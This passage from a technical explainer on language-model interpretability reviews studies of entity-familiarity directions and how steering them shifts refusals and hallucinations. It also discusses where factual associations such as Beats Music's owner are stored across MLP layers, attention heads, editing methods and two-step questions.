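Galeone and colleagues found that the angle doesn't predict behaviour either. Llama 3.2 1B had a similarity of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented entity, while Gemma made up most of its answers. Steering worked perfectly in a separate test on formatting, but a detection direction built from the model's activity was also close to perpendicular to the direction that controlled the format.

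They explain the gap by the model's tendency to copy the entity's name. For a question about Norlandia, the vocabulary projection at layer 25 gave about 99% probability to "Nor", and removing the detection direction hardly changed this. But a response that begins with "Norlandia" could then either invent a capital or say that the country is fictional. The copying also occurs with real entities, so it can't by itself explain why the model invents answers.

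Two of their own results suggest that the model does use some of the information. When they removed attention heads that seemed to carry the "known entity" signal, the model invented more answers, as expected if those heads normally help it refuse. When they removed all attention output from layer 17 onwards, the refusal rate for invented entities rose from 60% to 75%, while 95% of the answers about real entities were still correct. The extraction heads in layers 18 and 20 therefore aren't essential for easy questions.

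The researchers also tried tilting the detection direction by 15° towards the refusal direction. Compared with no steering, the tilted direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% on new questions about obviously invented entities, and from 13% to 60% on more plausible inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model falsely refused one of 55 questions about real entities. This test did not compare the tilted direction with the original. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the original produced 17 refusals and the tilted version 18, so the tilt itself may have added very little.

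### Steering familiarity in Gemma-4

In his study of graded familiarity, Brzezinka got much stronger control with a simple direction. He asked Gemma-4-12B about the famous, obscure and invented athletes from his Bielik study. He took the average vector for the famous athletes at layer 30, subtracted the average for the other two groups, and added multiples of the result at every position.

Without steering, the model refused 24% of questions about famous athletes and 73% of those about the others. Pushing towards unfamiliarity raised the first figure to 100%, and pushing towards familiarity lowered the second to zero. The model then wrote fluent, invented biographies. The pushes were also much smaller than those of Ferrando and colleagues. Brzezinka scaled them so that:

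length of push / length of vector = |α| / √3840 ≈ |α| / 62

He reached 100% refusals with α = −24 and zero refusals with α = 8, about 39% and 13% of the vector's length. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal, but at the relevant strengths they turned the output into nonsense. The effect therefore isn't generic, but directions other than familiarity might also cause it.

The familiarity direction was almost perpendicular to a separate refusal direction at layer 44 (cosine similarity −0.14), even though it strongly controlled whether the model refused. Among unfamiliar athletes, the familiarity score barely predicted which questions the model would refuse, but changing the score still controlled the refusals.

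Brzezinka cautions that the experiment shows the direction can control refusals, but not that the model's own familiarity signal normally does. He estimated the direction from the same athletes he tested it on, and applied it throughout the response instead of only where the model reads the question.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Push relative to vector length | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
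| Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, chat | About 200% | Nearly 100% refusals on unknown entities |
| Galeone and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, chat | About 21%, in layers 20 to 25 | Invented answers fall from about 70% to 40% |
| Brzezinka | Gemma-4-12B | 13% to 39% | Refusals move to 0% or 100% |

The choice of direction matters more than the strength of the push. Brzezinka's pushes were modest, so strength alone can't explain the differences. Many directions can separate real from invented names, and two that Galeone and colleagues built were almost perpendicular to each other. Some directions may reflect rare tokens or the wording of the question, which later layers don't use in producing an answer or a refusal. Brzezinka's direction also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, so it depended less on whether a name looked invented.

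The depth of the latent or direction may also matter. Galeone and colleagues amplified a latent in layer 22 of 26, so few later layers could respond to the change. The unknown-entity latent in layer 15 and Brzezinka's direction in layer 30 come before the layers where the refusal forms.

Familiarity can affect whether a model answers only if the model also has some tendency to refuse. Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM, another family of Polish models, all carried a familiarity signal in Brzezinka's tests, but the largest model in each family gave 1,600 answers and never refused. Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people but only 3% of those about real cities, so its refusals depend on the type of question as well as on recognition.

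Recognition can therefore influence whether a model answers, but it doesn't fully determine it. Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction from Gemma's weights, and the model refused less often. This is the clearest evidence that a model relies on such a signal even when it isn't artificially amplified. A stricter test would change the signal only at the name, use entities that weren't used to find the signal, and keep the change within the normal difference between a known and an unknown name.

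## What does enrichment show about where a fact is stored?

A model that recognises "Beats Music" and doesn't refuse to say who owns it still has to get "Apple" from its weights. Geva and colleagues concluded from their enrichment experiments that early MLP layers, as well as middle ones, store factual associations. But "where is the fact?" can mean four different things, and evidence about one often doesn't settle the others.

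| Question | For the owner of Beats Music |
|---|---|
| Which weights encode the association? | Which weights would differ if the model had learned that Google owned Beats Music? |
| Where does the attribute first become readable? | What is the earliest layer and position from which a researcher can decode "Apple"? |
| Which component delivers it to the answer? | What raises the score of "Apple" at the final word, "by"? |
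| Which weights can a researcher edit to change it? | Which changes make the model answer "Google" instead? |

Different tests can suggest that the same fact is stored in different layers. Suppose that the MLP in layer 4 of an invented model turns the name's tokens into a vector that identifies Beats Music. The MLP in layer 12 uses this vector to add a direction for Apple, and an attention head in layer 20 copies that direction to the token "by". Layer 12 encodes the association, and the head only copies the result. Vocabulary projection might not show "Apple" until layer 18, if the output layer can't read the direction any earlier. If a researcher instead inserts the layer 4 vector into another prompt and runs the remaining layers, "Apple" could seem to be present from layer 4. An edit to layer 6 could still make the model answer "Google" by adding a Google signal strong enough to outweigh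 the one for Apple.

### From readable attributes to stored facts

The argument that early MLP weights store facts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Partway through the network, the vector at the last token of a name contains many of the entity's attributes.
2. Early MLP layers put them there.
3. The model uses this vector to produce its answer.
4. Therefore, the weights of early MLP layers store the facts.

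The attributes rate only weakly supports the first premise, because it counts related words rather than facts. The swaps in *RAVEL* are better evidence, because they could change one attribute of a city, often without changing the others. The premise therefore holds for at least some well-known attributes.

Knocking out early MLP layers also interferes with assembling the name, so the knockout experiments don't show that these layers supply the attributes. The Google DeepMind study of athletes provides stronger evidence, because its simplified version of Pythia 2.8B couldn't link full names to sports without MLPs 2 to 6. This is probably the best evidence that facts are stored in early MLP weights, but it covers only three sports in one model.

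Good evidence indicates that the model uses the vector at the name. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the name in GPT-2 XL, the share of prompts in which attention extracted the answer fell by more than half, to 30.2%. Blocking attention to everything except the name reduced it to 31.5%, so extraction normally depends on both the name and the rest of the prompt. But the model would need the vector at "Music" just as much if that vector only identified Beats Music and a later component supplied the owner.

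Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong, because early MLP layers could contribute to an association that also depends on weights in later layers.

### Facts in the weights of attention heads

Geva and colleagues found some of those weights in attention heads. A head multiplies whatever vector it reads by a fixed matrix W. To see which words this matrix connects, they placed it between two copies of the embedding table E, which has one column per token:

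G = Eᵀ · W · E

G has a row and a column for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens. The row for "Beats" shows how much the head would raise the score of every other token if it read the plain embedding of "Beats". If "Apple" has one of the ten highest values in the row for any token in "Beats Music", the head counts as containing a mapping from Beats Music to Apple.

The researchers checked this for every extraction event, in which an attention layer's top word is the model's answer. They found a head with the right mapping in 30.2% of events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, 150 of the 1,200 heads contained these mappings. Most were in layers 24 to 45, far above the early MLP layers, and the heads that came up most often each contained hundreds.

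A head can therefore do two kinds of work. Suppose that the vector at the name is the sum of a part i that identifies Beats Music and a part a that represents its attributes. If u is the output layer's vector for "Apple", the head's contribution to the score of "Apple" is proportional to:

i · W · u + a · W · u

If the first term is large, the head itself links Beats Music to Apple, and if the second is large, the head passes on an attribute that earlier layers added. Both could matter for the same fact, in which case neither the MLP layers nor the head would store it alone.

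The percentages are only a rough guide to how often heads supply the association. In the running model, a head reads a vector that many layers have changed, so a search based on plain embeddings could miss mappings from the finished representation of a name. The search could also overstate what the heads contain, since each row belongs to a single token. A row can link "Beats" to "Apple", but the row for "Jordan" can't link Michael Jordan to basketball without doing the same for everyone else called Jordan.

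MLP layers at the end of the prompt also produce some answers. Geva and colleagues found that the answer was the top-ranked token in an MLP layer's output there in 31.3% of prompts, including some in which no attention layer had extracted it. Given this result and the large effects of these layers in *Relation Also Knows*, a late MLP layer could combine "Beats Music" with "owned by" and itself look up the owner.

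### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

Changing a fact by editing a layer doesn't by itself show that the layer stored it. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, changes the second matrix of a single MLP layer so that the subject's vector produces a new answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) applied ROME to 652 facts in GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding each fact's causal tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. The edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last. The researchers suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so.

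An edit can succeed without changing the original association, as the edit to layer 6 did in the invented model. Similarly, activating an entity cell can restore facts that the cell doesn't contain.

### Can a model look up a fact at any depth?

If a model could look up facts about an entity only in its early layers, it would have to identify the entity before those layers had run. This is easy when the prompt contains the name, but harder with a prompt such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to work out that the performer is John Lennon before it can find his wife, Yoko Ono.

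Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 two-step questions of this kind from Wikidata. They tested six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they removed questions it could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped the question about Lennon if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

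They then compared two groups of questions. In one, the model answered both the full question and its first step correctly. In the other, it answered each step correctly on its own but failed the full question. The groups contained between 172 and 656 questions per model.

To find out when the model identifies Lennon, the researchers inserted the vector at "Imagine" into a prompt that asks for a description. The model named the intermediate entity in 41% to 78% of cases. For questions that Llama 2 13B answered correctly, this first worked at about layer 8 of 40 on average. The final answer became readable at the last token at about layer 17. Blocking attention and examining the last token's vector indicated that information from the name usually moved to that token in the middle layers.

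The timing alone is weak evidence that a late first step explains the failures. In four of the six models, the intermediate entity appeared at a later layer in failed questions than in successful ones. The delay was clearest in Llama 3 8B, from layer 8.9 to 11.9. In the other two models, the entity appeared slightly earlier in failed questions.

Biran and colleagues therefore tested the explanation with an intervention called back-patching. They saved a vector from one layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same token in an earlier layer. The vector then passed through some of the layers a second time. The table shows the share of initially failed questions that the model answered correctly after back-patching between at least one pair of layers.

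| Model | Layers | Back-patching at the name | Back-patching at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 63% | 62% |

These figures show what back-patching can achieve if someone already knows the best pair of layers for each question. A model with 32 layers has about 500 possible pairs, and one with 80 has more than 3,000. With so many attempts, some correct answers could be due to chance. A fair control would patch in an unrelated vector the same number of times. Biran and colleagues say their method isn't yet practical for answering questions.

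Even so, the results suggest that the facts a layer can look up depend on its depth. If every layer could look up every fact, sending a vector back to an earlier layer should rarely help. At the last token of Llama 2 13B, the repairs mostly moved vectors from upper layers to lower ones, as one would expect if the lower layers contain facts that the upper ones lack.

However, the best source layers at the name were low in the network, where the model is still computing the first step. Some repairs there may simply give it more layers in which to identify Lennon.

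When a model answers a two-step question without help, the final answer usually becomes readable at the last token in the middle or upper layers, after the model has identified the intermediate entity. Biran and colleagues infer that the weights of these later layers also contain information needed for the second step. A model may therefore have more than one route to the same fact, perhaps one that starts in early layers when the prompt names Lennon and another that starts in later layers when the model must first identify him. The second route may exist for fewer facts, which would explain why models often answer each step correctly on its own but fail the combined question.

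### Later work on two-step questions

*Back Attention* (2025) supports part of this explanation and divides the lookup further. It places the links from an entity to its features in layers 7 to 20, and the links from those features and a relation to the answer in layers 20 to 31. On questions the model got wrong, features related to the intermediate entity reached the end of the prompt at about layer 28, leaving only a few layers for the second step. These features also made the model more likely to answer with the intermediate entity itself. On this account, recalling the owner of Beats Music depends on two sets of weights, one that supplies features of Beats Music and another that turns those features and "owned by" into "Apple".

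*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also found a division by depth, with the transition at layer 5 in the model it examined. After that layer, the probability of the final answer began to rise at the second relation.

Longer questions don't always follow this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. For two-step questions in Llama 3, the intermediate entity became readable at the name at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last token at layer 10.1. For four-step questions, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate entity became readable at the name (layer 5.6).

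The researchers propose that the wording of a question can activate likely answers at the last token, before the model has worked through the steps. They found that corrupting this early activity in GPT-J lowered the probability of the right answer more than corrupting the vectors at the name did. In Llama 3, the early activity mattered much less than the activity at the name.

Liu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model also knew every separate step. This doesn't exclude shortcuts, which Biran and colleagues had tried to remove, so the early answers may be good guesses. Either way, the layer where an answer first becomes readable need not be the layer where the model looks up the fact.

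### Edited facts that the model can't use

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested the role of depth by supplying the correct intermediate entity. Shi saved the vector for an entity such as Japan from the sentence "This is about Japan", then inserted it into a question about that country, at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of" a named person.

Inserting the vector in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, or layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B, raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Accuracy was 22–34% when the question named the country, so the inserted vector recovered most of the possible gain. Inserting it in late layers didn't help. This is cleaner evidence than back-patching provides that the second step needs the entity early enough, because the vector's content is known.

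Shi also tested AlphaEdit, a method that changes a fact by editing early MLP layers. Suppose someone uses it to make a model place Apple's headquarters in Paris, then asks where the owner of Beats Music is based. The model has to infer that the owner is Apple. When the prompt didn't name the entity whose fact was edited, the models gave the new answer only 2% to 12% of the time.

One explanation is that the edited layers recognise Apple from the tokens of its name but not from an inferred representation. Another is that the model looks up the headquarters in later layers, where the old association remains. Under either explanation, the edited weights control the answer to a direct question but not every use of the fact.

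Fine-tuning had a different weakness. The models repeated a new fact 97% to 100% of the time, but answered only about 30% of the 213 questions that required them to use it as an intermediate step. Testing only whether they could repeat the fact would have missed this problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector at the description of the new entity usually remained closer to the old entity than to the new one. When Shi added a training term that moved this vector towards the new entity, accuracy rose to between 62% and 71% across three models.

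### Two peaks in SCAN

In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that contribute to a fact by replacing its MLP layers with transcoders. For each of 1,000 factual prompts, they built a graph of the active features in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. They estimated the influence of one feature on another as:

influence ≈ z · ∂M/∂z

Here z is the earlier feature's activation, and M is the later feature's activation. The derivative measures how much M changes when z changes slightly. The researchers then added up direct and indirect influences and kept the features with the largest totals.

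The selected features peaked in shallow layers at the last token of the subject and in middle-to-deep layers at the last token of the prompt. About half were at the last token of the prompt, and the two positions together accounted for more than 75%. The researchers suggest that shallow MLP layers represent the subject and deeper ones combine it with the relation to retrieve the answer.

This is consistent with both early and late MLP layers contributing to recall, but the peaks are in the number of features, which doesn't measure how much of the fact each layer stores. The graphs also have no separate nodes for attention heads, so a subject–attribute mapping in a head's weights would appear only as a connection between nodes.

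The researchers call the last subject token the main location of information specific to a fact. They base this on how much the selected features overlap between prompts:

overlap = number of shared features / number of features in either prompt

In Qwen3-8B, the features active at the last subject token had an average overlap of 0.59 between a prompt and its paraphrase, but only 0.16 between prompts about different subjects. Across all selected features, the overlap was 0.26 for paraphrases and 0.30 for different subjects. One reason is that many features at other positions represent general categories. For example, prompts about the native languages of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and Arend Lijphart, both Dutch speakers, shared two features that promote the names of languages.

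But a paraphrase about Stieltjes still contains his name, so features that identify him would overlap even if they contained nothing about his language. The result therefore shows that the features are specific to the subject, but not necessarily to the fact. Comparing a prompt about his language with one about his profession would help distinguish these possibilities. If the same features at his name mattered equally for both answers, they would more likely represent him than either fact.

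### What would be a defensible claim about location?

A claim about where a fact is stored needs to specify the model, the kind of fact, the token position and the test, because the evidence is too limited to show that early MLP layers store facts in general. For example, five early MLP layers in Pythia 2.8B contain weights that help link athletes' names to one of three sports. For most other facts, the evidence supports a claim about processing rather than storage. Early MLP layers at the name help produce a representation that the model needs for its answer, but their weights may not contain the whole association.

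Researchers could test more directly where a model stores the owner of Beats Music by training two copies of it on texts that differ only in whether Apple or Google is the owner. They could then swap weights between the copies, first one layer at a time, then groups of layers, attention heads and embeddings. If the answer changed from "Apple" to "Google" only when they swapped certain weights, those weights would be the best candidates for storing the difference.

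The test should also include questions about where the owner of Beats Music has its headquarters, with some naming Beats Music and others only describing it. If different swaps changed the answers to direct and indirect questions, the model would have more than one way to retrieve the fact, and no single layer would be the fact's location.
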